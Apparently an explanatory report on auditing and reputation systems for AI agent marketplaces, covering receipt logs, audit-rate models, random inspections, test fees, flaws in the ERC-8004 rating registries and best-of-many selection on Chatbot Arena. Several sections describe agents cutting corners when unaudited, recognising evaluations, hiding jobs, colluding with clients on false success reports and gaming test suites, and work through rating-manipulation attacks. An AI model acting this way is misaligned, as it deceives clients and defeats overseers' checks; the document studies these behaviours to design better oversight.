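This design protects owners from their agents and from the companies that run those agents. A prospective client may also need protection from the owner, who can read all the receipts but show only the good ones. The owner could let clients count the receipts without reading them, because each receipt carries an unencrypted reference derived from the agent's access token. But an agent may have several tokens, and the owner could disclose the reference for only one.

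Receipts from services can reveal jobs that are missing from an agent's own chain. If a code repository has receipts for 1,200 patches from the repair agent, and the agent's chain lists 1,000 jobs, the agent probably left about 200 jobs off the chain.

A log must also return every matching receipt. If it contains twenty and its operator returns only ten, those ten will still pass every cryptographic check. Figuera suggests that readers download the whole log, consult several independent logs, or ask the operator to sign a statement that the list is complete.

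*Agent Authenticator*, a design from November 2026, keeps the record in a separate program that holds the agent's credentials. The agent needs this program's signature for every call to an outside service, so the program can record each call, including those it blocks. The program also sends out a signed signal at intervals. If an administrator switches the program off, the signal stops, and others can prove there was a gap. Actions that need no credentials, such as editing a local file, enter the record only if the agent's own software reports them, and the program labels those entries as self-reported.

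### Jobs that leave no trace

No log can show a job that took place entirely outside the system. Figuera notes that an owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent did nothing or worked somewhere else. Iftode makes the same point about time stamps, which protect what an agent recorded but don't show that it recorded everything. The draft recommends contracts that specify what an agent must record, so that a missing entry is a breach.

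Two parties can also agree to hide a failure. If one bad report would cost the repair agent 19 in future profit, and a botched job has cost the client far less, the agent can pay the client for a false report of success and leave both better off. Requiring a second signature doesn't help when both signers want the same false record. Reid and colleagues note more generally that a signed record commits the signer to an account of what happened but doesn't prove it. If the two parties agree before the job not to open a receipt, they don't leave a gap in the record either.

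Clients could refuse to work off the record, but those that expect a discount and don't care about later clients have little reason to. Offering to work off the record is still risky for the agent if some of its clients are auditors.

### How often to audit

Economists since Townsend (1979) have studied costly verification, in which one party knows a result, such as a borrower's income, and the other can check it only at a cost. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, describe a main finding of this literature, which is that it is often best to check only reports on one side of a cutoff. For example, a lender needs to examine a borrower's books only when the borrower says it can't repay. The repair agent is tempted to exaggerate its success, so a marketplace should audit the jobs that the agent reports as successful and accept its admissions of failure.

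Suppose an auditor checks each repair with probability q and can always tell whether the agent cut corners. If it did, clients refuse to trust it for the next k periods. Cutting corners saves the agent b today. Being caught costs it δ(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ), the same as taking a new name that clients won't trust for k periods. The agent works honestly if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

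q × δ(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) ≥ b

The lowest audit rate that deters it is therefore

q = b(1 − δ) / (δ(1 − δᵏ))

The table uses b = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, as before. The last column assumes that an audit costs 2, which is what the agent earns on two trusted jobs.

| Periods without trust (k) | Loss if caught | Lowest audit rate | Audit cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end | 19 | 2.6% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 4.1% | 0.08 |
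| 10 | 7.6 | 6.6% | 0.13 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 9.9% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 53% | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0 | No rate is enough | – |

If a caught agent can return immediately under a new name that clients trust, auditing every job won't deter it unless it also has a stake to lose. If it has to wait one period before returning, the audits needed to deter it cost more than it earns. Audits are cheap only when a marketplace has already made it hard for agents to replace their names.

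The required audit rate rises in proportion to the temptation. The marketplace would have to audit 26% of jobs to deter the theft worth 5 from the earlier example if exclusion is permanent, and 99% if exclusion lasts six periods.

The rate also has to be higher if the auditor sees only whether the patch works. Let h be the chance that a careful repair fails an audit and d the chance that a careless one does. If one failed audit leads to permanent exclusion, the lowest rate is

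q = b(1 − δ) / (δ(d − h − bh))

With h = 0.1 and d = 0.7, this is 4.8%, and an honest agent again earns 0.92 per job on average.

Audits can also make it worthwhile for an agent to admit its failures. Suppose the agent knows when a patch has failed. It pays 0.85 for each failure it admits, and loses all future business if an audit finds one that it hid. Future business is worth 17.4 to the agent, so at an audit rate of 5%, hiding a failure costs it 0.87 on average, slightly more than admitting it. The agent therefore admits every failure. It also works carefully, because careless work would save it 0.50 but fail 60 percentage points more often, adding 0.51 in charges. The agent still earns about 0.92 per job, but clients now learn of all its failures, and an honest agent never loses its business through bad luck.

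Achim and Knoepfle derive a similar arrangement. In their model, an agent that reports a breach of the rules pays a fine, but faces no inspections until it complies again. It pays less if it reports early, so it has no reason to wait and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection. They use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the danger of self-reports that nobody checks. By 2018 the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify nearly all of its own work, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

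### Random and scheduled audits

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) asked when a regulator should inspect a firm. In their model, the firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. Effort makes high quality more likely, but quality changes only occasionally, and only an inspection reveals it. Inspections are costly, so the regulator wants as few as possible.

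If the firm knows the inspection dates in advance, it has little reason to make an effort just after an inspection and may improve only in time for the next one. The regulator has to schedule inspections close enough together to motivate the firm even at the start of each interval, which gives the firm more incentive than necessary later on. Random inspections at a constant rate keep the incentive the same at all times.

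For example, suppose events that can change the firm's quality arrive about once a year, effort costs half of what a perfect reputation earns, and the firm discounts future profit by 10% a year. Under the formulas of Varas and colleagues, inspections must then take place every six and a half months if they are scheduled, but only every nine months on average if they are random.

Scheduled inspections are better than random ones for gathering information, because the regulator knows the firm's quality just after an inspection and would learn little from another. When the regulator also cares about incentives, the best policy can combine the two methods. The regulator leaves each firm uninspected for a period after its last inspection, then inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times.

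A period without inspections works in this model because a firm that stops making an effort is likely to have lower quality when inspections resume. But the repair agent's operator can switch from a cheap AI model to a good one just before inspections resume, so the agent would cut corners until then. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the cost of predictable inspections grows without limit as the effects of past effort become shorter-lived, while the cost of random inspections falls. Random audits therefore suit software agents especially well.

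But the agent has to believe the audits will happen. If it always works honestly, the auditor expects to find nothing and can save money by skipping audits. Varas and colleagues assume the regulator has committed to its policy. Achim and Knoepfle drop this assumption and find that the inspector then gains nothing from randomness. An agent can tell when an inspector skips a scheduled inspection, but not when an inspector skips a random one.

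Achim and Knoepfle suggest that one body should plan the inspections and another carry them out, with public records of how they chose the sample. A marketplace could publish the hash of a secret random number before each day's jobs, then use the number to choose which jobs to audit. After the marketplace revealed the number, anyone could check that it had audited the jobs that the number selected.

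### Audits the agent cannot recognise

An agent that can recognise an audit will work carefully on the audited job and cut corners on the others. Recent language models show signs of recognising when someone is evaluating them.

The audit rate therefore has to be high enough within every group of jobs that the agent can tell apart. Suppose a marketplace audits 5% of all jobs by sending test jobs from accounts less than a week old, and such accounts send 10% of all jobs. Half of the jobs from new accounts are audits, and the 90% of jobs that come from older accounts are never audited. The repair agent would do careful work for new accounts and careless work for everyone else, even though the overall audit rate is nearly twice the 2.6% that should deter it.

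The marketplace also has to audit more jobs if the agent can recognize some of the audits. If the agent spots nine in ten audits and never mistakes an ordinary job for an audit, the marketplace has to audit about 21% of jobs so that audits still make up 2.6% of the jobs that look ordinary to the agent.

If a marketplace selects real jobs for audit only after the agent has delivered them, nothing about a job can warn the agent that it will be audited. The auditor then has to judge the work from what remains, such as the patch and the testing service's receipts, and needs the client's permission to look at the code.

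Test clients are still useful for detecting offers to work off the record, which wouldn't show up in any sample of recorded jobs. If such a deal gains the agent 0.5 and exposure would exclude it permanently, the agent should expect to lose by making the offer when more than 2.6% of the clients who might receive it are test clients.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds that agents may learn to pass standard test suites without being good at the work, and recommends generating new tasks for each check. It also recommends randomly assigning the people or programs that verify the work, because an agent that knows its verifier in advance can arrange a false approval.

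### Charging for the chance to be tested

Auditors can only sample work that an agent has done for others. A new agent has done none, so its operator may offer test results instead. These mean little if the operator picked the best of an unknown number of attempts. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make such results trustworthy even if nobody knows that number.

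The main example is a company that knows its drug doesn't work. A clinical trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug passes it 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, the company loses $5 million on average by running a trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average and applies. Suppose ineffective drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1, and effective ones pass 80% of the time. If all the companies apply, 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective, although the trial hasn't changed.

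To keep ineffective applicants away, the regulator has to make sure that

chance of passing when ineffective × reward ≤ fee

With a fee of 1 and a reward of 20, an ineffective agent must have at most a 5% chance of passing. Repeated attempts don't help it, because at a 5% pass rate an agent that keeps trying until it passes pays an average of 20 in fees, which equals the reward. The agent can hide its failed attempts, but it doesn't get those fees back.

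Suppose a marketplace charges the careful and careless agents from earlier (with success rates of 90% and 30%) a fee of 1 to attempt five new repairs.

| Good repairs required | Careless agent passes | Careful agent passes | Largest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% | 6 |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 92% | 32 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.24% | 59% | 411 |

If passing is worth 20, the marketplace can accept four good repairs out of five. A careless agent would pay a fee of 1 to win 0.6 on average, while a careful agent would win 18.4. If passing is worth 100, the marketplace has to require all five repairs to be good or raise the fee to at least 3.1. Otherwise careless agents will apply in large numbers.

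Bates and colleagues applied the same test to simplified versions of US drug approval, assuming that trials cost $50 million. Under a rule requiring two successful trials, a company with a placebo would lose about $49 million on average if approval were worth $1 billion, but gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. Under a looser rule requiring only one success in two trials, the company would gain an average of $444 million if approval were worth $10 billion.

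The reward can vary with the evidence instead of being all or nothing. Bates and colleagues use an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the applicant is ineffective. The marketplace can safely let an agent earn up to its fee multiplied by its e-value. In the repair market, one such e-value starts at 1, triples after each good repair and is divided by 7 after each bad one. For a careless agent, the average after one more repair is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1 times the previous value, so the agent can't gain on average by doing more repairs or choosing when to stop. A careful agent's e-value usually grows quickly, reaching 81 after four good repairs in a row.

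Bates and colleagues prove that when a marketplace does not know how many applicants are ineffective, the contracts with the best worst-case outcome are exactly those under which ineffective agents expect no profit. Under any other contract, clients would be worse off than without the scheme if nearly all applicants were ineffective. This could realistically happen where an operator can submit a thousand copies of a careless agent.

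The method relies on the agent paying for every attempt before it knows the result. If the tasks are public, an operator can practise on them privately and pay for an attempt only when its agent is sure to pass. The model also assumes that the applicant can't change its quality. A careless agent could use an expensive AI model for the test and switch back afterwards, so a marketplace that tests ability still needs audits to check conduct.

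In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) consider applicants who aren't certain of their own quality but know more about it than the regulator does. A single standard is then too strict for promising applicants or too lenient for doubtful ones. Shi and colleagues have the regulator offer a menu of contracts, each with its own standard, fee and reward, and let applicants choose.

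Suppose passing is worth 20 in the repair market. One contract costs 5 and requires four good repairs out of five, and the other costs 1 and requires all five. Operators do best to buy the easier test if they think their agent is more than 57% likely to be careful, and the stricter one if they think the chance is between 8% and 57%. Those below 8% do best to stay out. The operators' choices reveal their private beliefs, and the agents more likely to be careless face the stricter test.

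Shi and colleagues characterise all the menus that give each applicant the standard a fully informed regulator would have chosen. If the regulator can set the fees and rewards freely, such a menu can cost almost no more than a single contract. They illustrate the results with made-up data and assume that applicants can't tamper with the test.

### Matching the check to the job

A marketplace can check a patch in seconds with an automated test or pay an expert to spend a day on it. Chishti and colleagues propose that every entry in a record include the verification method and its strength, with automated scans the weakest and expert review under simulated attack the strongest. An agent would have a separate record for each kind of work, and stronger and more recent checks would count for more.

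Chishti and colleagues give the example of a client that needs a security audit for a program controlling $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a success rate of 92%, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security jobs. A newer agent has completed only 50 debugging jobs but 30 security audits, with a success rate of 85% on the audits, all reviewed by experts. A single overall score would favour the first agent. Their rules exclude the debugging jobs and favour the second. The marketplace could turn the first agent away or require a larger deposit from it, and could let it build a better security record on smaller jobs under expert review.

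Chishti and colleagues have not tested the framework, and they say nobody yet has a good way to measure how strong a check is. The audit-rate formula gives a partial answer. Deterrence depends on the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an audit catches careless work. Suppose an automated check costs 0.01 and catches one careless repair in five, while an expert review costs 2 and catches nine in ten. If exclusion is permanent, a marketplace could deter careless work by checking 13% of jobs automatically, at a cost of 0.0013 per job, or by having experts review 2.9%, at a cost of 0.058.

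The automated check is about 44 times cheaper than expert review, but it deters the agent only if the agent can't predict which careless repairs it will miss. If the agent learns that the check never finds faults in code that handles payments, it can cut corners there without risk, however many jobs the marketplace checks. Expert review is worth its price mainly where an agent might learn which faults the automated check misses and a missed fault would be expensive.

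### What cryptographic proofs can certify

Signatures, hashes and public logs can show who made an entry, what order the entries came in and whether anyone has changed them since. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) combines these properties in a definition of agent nonrepudiation. The designer lists the kinds of action that need an entry, such as tool calls and file changes. Each entry must record the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence, in a way that neither the agent nor its operator can later deny, or change without detection. The guarantee covers what the system logged at the time. A reader can't check an entry just by running the agent again, because the output may differ.

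A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The repair agent might prove that a patch passed all the client's tests while keeping the code secret. The proof wouldn't show whether the tests were any good or whether the agent had left out other jobs.

Claims about the physical world are harder to prove. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its launch in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from a UK research agency, is working on this problem. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a supplier whose agent says the company has a low carbon footprint, but whose emissions records are confidential. A proof can show that the supplier added up its figures correctly, but something else, such as a signature from the meter that took the readings, has to show that the figures are real. CCTI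 hypothesizes that agents could reach agreements based on such proofs.

### Privacy and cost

A full record of an agent's jobs also reveals its clients' affairs, such as when their software broke and whom they hired to fix it. Hashes and encryption hide the content of Figuera's receipts, but the log still shows which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same access token. Audits of finished jobs are more intrusive, because the auditor has to see the work. Chishti and colleagues note that companies with private code may not allow this. Their paper considers zero-knowledge proofs, which take a lot of computing, and differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random errors to published data.

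Random errors in published audit results weaken the agent's incentive to behave well. Suppose the auditor protects clients by reversing each result with 20% probability before publishing it. Careful repairs then appear to fail 26% of the time instead of 10%, and careless ones 62% instead of 70%. The lowest audit rate that keeps the agent behaving well rises from 4.8% to 11%, and an honest agent's average payoff drops from 0.92 to 0.64. If clients can accept a single trusted auditor, a marketplace would do better to let that auditor see the true results and publish only the auditor's decision to list or suspend the agent.

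Receipts require little computation or storage. On a laptop, Figuera's software took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one, and each takes up less than half a kilobyte. An owner could verify 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. But services would be creating receipts for somebody else's benefit, and Figuera reports that none had adopted the system when the paper appeared in May 2026. Clients might persuade them to adopt it by preferring agents that use services with receipts, although Figuera offers no evidence that this would be enough.

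Audits cost much more than receipts. Jin and colleagues found that the average agent payment was 5.5 cents. At that average, a marketplace that spent a tenth of each payment on audits and audited 2.6% of jobs would have about 21 cents per audit. That could pay for an automated check by a language model but not for an expert, so human review is realistic only for much larger jobs.

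## Testing deployed records: an agent registry and a model leaderboard

Two well-known sources of public records on AI agents and models have opposite weaknesses. In the ERC-8004 registries, almost anyone can add an entry, including a fake one, for a few cents. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, developers could test many versions of a model in private and release only the one that scored best. Checking only for fake entries would detect the registries' problem but not this selection.

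### What ERC-8004 records

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries that run as programs on a blockchain and record agents' identities, their reputations and independent checks of their work. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and, a few days later, on two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base. According to *AgentValve*, operators had registered more than 550,000 agents in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

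The identity registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where clients can reach it. Xiong and colleagues collected every entry on the three networks up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed a service.

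Any account can rate an agent in the reputation registry, except those of the agent's owner and operators. A rating consists of a number, up to two tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment. The registry has no official score. To get the mean of an agent's ratings, a reader must list the clients whose ratings should count. According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a guide to one version of the registries, this requirement reduces the risk from fake reviewers.

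The validation registry would hold the results of independent checks, each scored from 0 to 100. Only the agent's owner or operator can request a check, and the request names the validator. Unlike an audit, this lets the agent choose which jobs are checked. The repair agent could test its patches privately and request a public check only for those that passed. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry in operation on the three networks, and Chain.Love describes this part of the standard as still under revision.

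Only the client who posted an entry can revoke it. Revoking takes the rating out of the mean and adds a flag, but the entry stays on the blockchain. The repair agent can still pay an unhappy client to revoke a complaint, and readers won't notice unless they count revoked entries. Quicknode (2026) describes a score that leaves out revoked ratings but treats frequent revocations as a sign of unreliability. This makes buying a client's silence less attractive, but it also lets rivals easily harm an agent by posting praise for it and then revoking it.

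### When agents chose their reviewers

Early drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* gave the rated agent more control. In the August 2025 version by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to give feedback. A later draft kept this rule but made the authorisation a signed message, which the client had to submit with its rating.

The agent was supposed to sign the authorisation when it accepted the task, before it knew how it would go. But it could refuse to sign for clients who seemed likely to complain. It also chose when the authorisation expired, so an agent whose faults take months to appear could have given its clients only a week to rate it.

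Authorisation also failed to keep out fake reviewers, since an operator could authorise its own accounts. The later draft acknowledged that such attacks were still possible. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one contributor recommended dropping the authorisation requirement, arguing that it discouraged feedback without improving its quality. The January 2026 version dropped it. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, which follows that version, lets clients post feedback without the agent's permission. It also replaces the earlier score of 0 to 100 with a number that can be negative and almost any size.

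In the August draft, each authorisation created a public event, so readers could have compared how often an agent authorised feedback with how many ratings it received. The live registries have no such event. They show who left feedback but not how many clients an agent has served.

### Four tests of the ratings

Xiong and colleagues asked whether a client could rely on the mean of all an agent's ratings. They tested whether the ratings measure the same thing, whether a few hostile entries can move the mean, whether the entries come from real interactions, and whether manipulation costs more than it gains. The mean failed all four tests. The standard warns against using this mean and leaves it to other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that those services do not yet exist.

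The ratings aren't comparable because clients can use the number field for anything. Some entries are marks out of 5 or out of 100, while others are yes-or-no answers, response times or dollars of revenue. Of the 764 entries above 100 on Base, 730 are revenue figures. Averaging only entries with the same tag doesn't fix this. Of the 19 Ethereum entries tagged "review", at least half are 4 or lower and about a quarter are 86 or higher, apparently because some clients marked out of 5 and others out of 100. If one client gives the repair agent 5 out of 5 and another gives it 100 out of 100, its mean is 52.5, which looks mediocre.

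If scores measured an agent's quality, its scores on two networks should tend to agree. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found almost no correlation (0.05).

The mean is also easy to move. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, a new rating v changes the mean to

(nm + v) / (n + 1)

An attacker who wants the mean to equal T therefore posts

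v = (n + 1)T − nm

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, for a total of about 155,045. A single rating of −155,045 would bring both the total and the mean to zero. The registry accepts values down to −10³⁸, so no realistic number of honest ratings can protect an agent from this attack.

Attackers can raise an agent's mean rating even if they can't post ratings above 100. An agent with n ratings and a mean of m needs n(90 − m)/10 more ratings of 100 to reach a mean of 90. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more. Xiong and colleagues found that, among agents rated on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each network needed only one such rating.

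To test whether feedback came from real interactions, they looked for evidence of payment. Almost no entries included any, so they also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 payments use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The others could still have been real clients if they used a free service, paid in another way or paid from a different account. But many entries are hard to explain as reviews of a service. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no registration file, so clients could not have found or used them through the registry.

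A claim of payment doesn't make an entry more credible, because the registry doesn't check the claim. On Base, 92.6% of entries that claimed proof of payment came from reviewers whom Xiong and colleagues flagged as coordinated, the same share as among entries with no evidence.

Manipulation often takes only one rating, so it typically costs a single transaction fee. The median fee ranged from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. An attacker can't expect to capture all of an agent's business, but an extra 1% of that median would cover the Base fee more than twice.

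### How the researchers identified coordinated reviewers

Xiong and colleagues also looked for signs that manipulation was already happening. A new account usually needs some of the network's own currency to pay fees, so someone has to send it a first payment. The researchers traced each reviewer's first payment to its sender, then to whoever had first funded that sender, and so on. If several reviewers' trails led to the same account, even across networks, the researchers flagged them as a coordinated group.

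| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged entries | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

This method can flag innocent reviewers. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may send it to thousands of customers from the same account. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders, but not exchanges. A marketplace that pays its customers' first fees would create the same pattern. So would a company that funds fifty client agents from one account, even if each agent reported its own experience honestly.

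The method can also miss coordinated reviewers if their operator funds each account from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction.

Some flagged groups seem to have tried to promote particular agents. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 entries about only three agents, and 89% of the entries gave a rating of 100. Among Ethereum agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged entries lowered the median agent's score by 11 points.

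On BNB Smart Chain the motive is less clear. One group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 entries, about three-quarters of all feedback on that network. Most of these entries gave a rating of 70, often with the tag "personality". Removing flagged entries there typically raised an agent's score, whereas removing sellers' praise of themselves would be expected to lower it. The group may have been an automated rating service, a test or an attempt to make the network look busy. The shares in the table are therefore better evidence of common funding than of fraud.

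None of the four tests depends on these flags, so the ratings would still be unreliable if many flagged reviewers were innocent. Feedback on Ethereum is also scarce. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, counted 34,019 agents there up to 9 June 2026. About 95% had no client feedback, 4% had feedback from one client, and only 35 agents had feedback from more than four.

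A client can learn almost nothing from a single good rating when any careless agent can buy one for 5.5 cents. A lack of feedback is also hard to interpret. People who replied to OB-David's post pointed out that agents do much of their work off the blockchain, so an agent with no feedback may still be busy.

### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

- Apply one standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide inactive agents from searches.
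- Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and define one tag for an overall rating.
- Replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean (which leaves out the most extreme ratings), and cap each reviewer's influence.
- Require every entry to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Make it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it.
- Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, limit each group's influence, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to accounts with the same funding as the owner's.

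Several of these changes work only in combination. If the registry only limited ratings to between 0 and 100, an attacker could still bring the most-rated agent's mean below 90 with 171 ratings of 0, which would cost 46 cents at Base's median fee. A median is harder to move because the attacker needs about as many fake ratings as real ones, but 1,552 fake ratings would still cost only about $4.20. Using a median gives real protection only if each reviewer's influence is capped and new reviewers are expensive to create. Scores based on the flow of trust, described earlier, avoid this problem by limiting what a whole group of fake reviewers can add.

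Grouping reviewers by funding source would reduce the influence of fake accounts, but also that of honest clients who use a popular exchange. Verifying reviewers' identities would be fairer to these clients but would reduce privacy somewhat.

The recommendations are mostly about making existing entries more credible, and they don't directly show how many jobs never received an entry. Payment records could supply that number, but the link between payments and agents is often missing. Of 669 feedback entries on Base with an x402 payment identifier, 668 led to one escrow account that many agents share. The payments were real, but the transfers didn't show which agent had earned them. The registry would need to record the agent and the job with each payment.

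Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving their comments, but don't say what the comments were. The drafts show that the proposers see the registry as a public store of feedback in a common format and expect other services to compute scores from it, for example by rating the reviewers. This is a reasonable defence of the registry as an archive, but it doesn't help a program that already uses the registry's mean to decide whom to pay.

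### Choosing the best of many leaderboard scores

Chatbot Arena shows users the answers of two unnamed language models and asks which is better. It converts the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that an undisclosed policy let a small group of providers privately test many variants of a model and release only the best. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

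Willison, a software developer, quotes the paper's account of how its researchers discovered the private tests. They had submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that it appeared in fewer comparisons than proprietary models. They learned about the tests when they asked the site's organisers about this in November 2024. The next month, the organisers published a testing policy and committed to showing models at a consistent rate, but the researchers reported that differences continued. The researchers had an interest in the outcome because their model competed on the same leaderboard.

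In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider can submit as many public and private variants as it likes, as long as the site has capacity, and that large companies submit more because they develop more models. It also disputed the claim that submitting the same model twice can produce substantially different scores. In the disputed example, the scores were 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of about 27 and 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

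Equal access makes the rule fairer to providers but doesn't make the scores more accurate. A provider that tests many variants and keeps the best score benefits from such chance differences, even if all its variants are equally good.

Suppose a provider tests N equally good variants, and each score equals the variants' shared true level plus a random error. If the margin of about 20 points is a 95% confidence interval, the standard error is about 10 points. The chance that all N errors are below a given value t is the chance that one error is below t, raised to the power N, so the best score tends to rise as N grows. For two variants, the better score is on average 10/√π, or about 5.6 points, above the true level.

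| Variants tested | Expected best score, in points above the true level | Chance of beating an equally good rival that tested one variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 67% |
| 5 | 11.6 | 83% |
| 10 | 15.4 | 91% |
| 27 | 20.0 | 96% |
| 100 | 25.1 | 99% |

The last column follows from symmetry. If one provider tests 27 variants, its rival tests one, and all 28 are equally good, then each variant is equally likely to have the highest score. The first provider therefore wins 27 times in 28.

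On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 20 points means that users prefer the model's answer about 53% of the time. This difference in quality is small, but it can change the order of closely ranked models. If the margin of error is 27 points instead of 20, the expected gain from testing 27 variants rises to about 28 points. Collecting four times as many votes for each variant would halve that gain.

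A published margin of error describes the uncertainty in one score chosen in advance, so it doesn't correct for this selection. With 27 equally good variants, the best score's 95% interval has about a 50% chance of lying entirely above their true level.

In practice, some variants are better than others, and a provider has a good reason to release the best one. Suppose the variants' true levels also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of 27 scores would then be about 28 points above the variants' mean level, and about half of that lead would be real. The site could remove the other half by discarding the votes from private tests and scoring the released model on new votes. If it used the old votes, it would need to publish how many variants the provider had tested.

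### Questions for an assessor

The four tests that Xiong and colleagues applied to ERC-8004 would not have found this distortion, because it comes from scores that readers never see. Every vote on Chatbot Arena still compares two real answers and contributes to scores on the same scale.

An assessor should therefore ask about missing results before fake ones. Some of the questions below are easy to answer by experiment. For example, the assessor can register a test agent, rate it from an account that has never used it, and see whether the score changes.

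| | Question | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can the operator escape a bad record? | Replacing the identity costs less than one act of misconduct earns. |
| 2 | Can readers count the jobs or tests behind the record? | The rated party can run a job or test that leaves no public trace. |
| 3 | Who decides which results others see? | The rated party picks its reviewers, the jobs that validators check, or the score to publish. |
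| 4 | What happens when somebody withdraws an entry? | The score changes, and readers can't tell that an entry is missing. |
| 5 | Do entries come from real interactions? | An account that has never dealt with the agent can post a rating that counts. |
| 6 | Do the entries measure the same thing? | Marks out of 5 and marks out of 100 go into the same average. |
| 7 | How far can one party move the score? | One person, using one account or many, can take an established agent from the top of the scale to the bottom. |
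| 8 | Does manipulation cost more than it gains? | The fees for enough fake entries are lower than the profit from the extra business. |
| 9 | Does the score predict later work? | On jobs that someone else picks at random, agents with high scores do no better than agents with low ones. |
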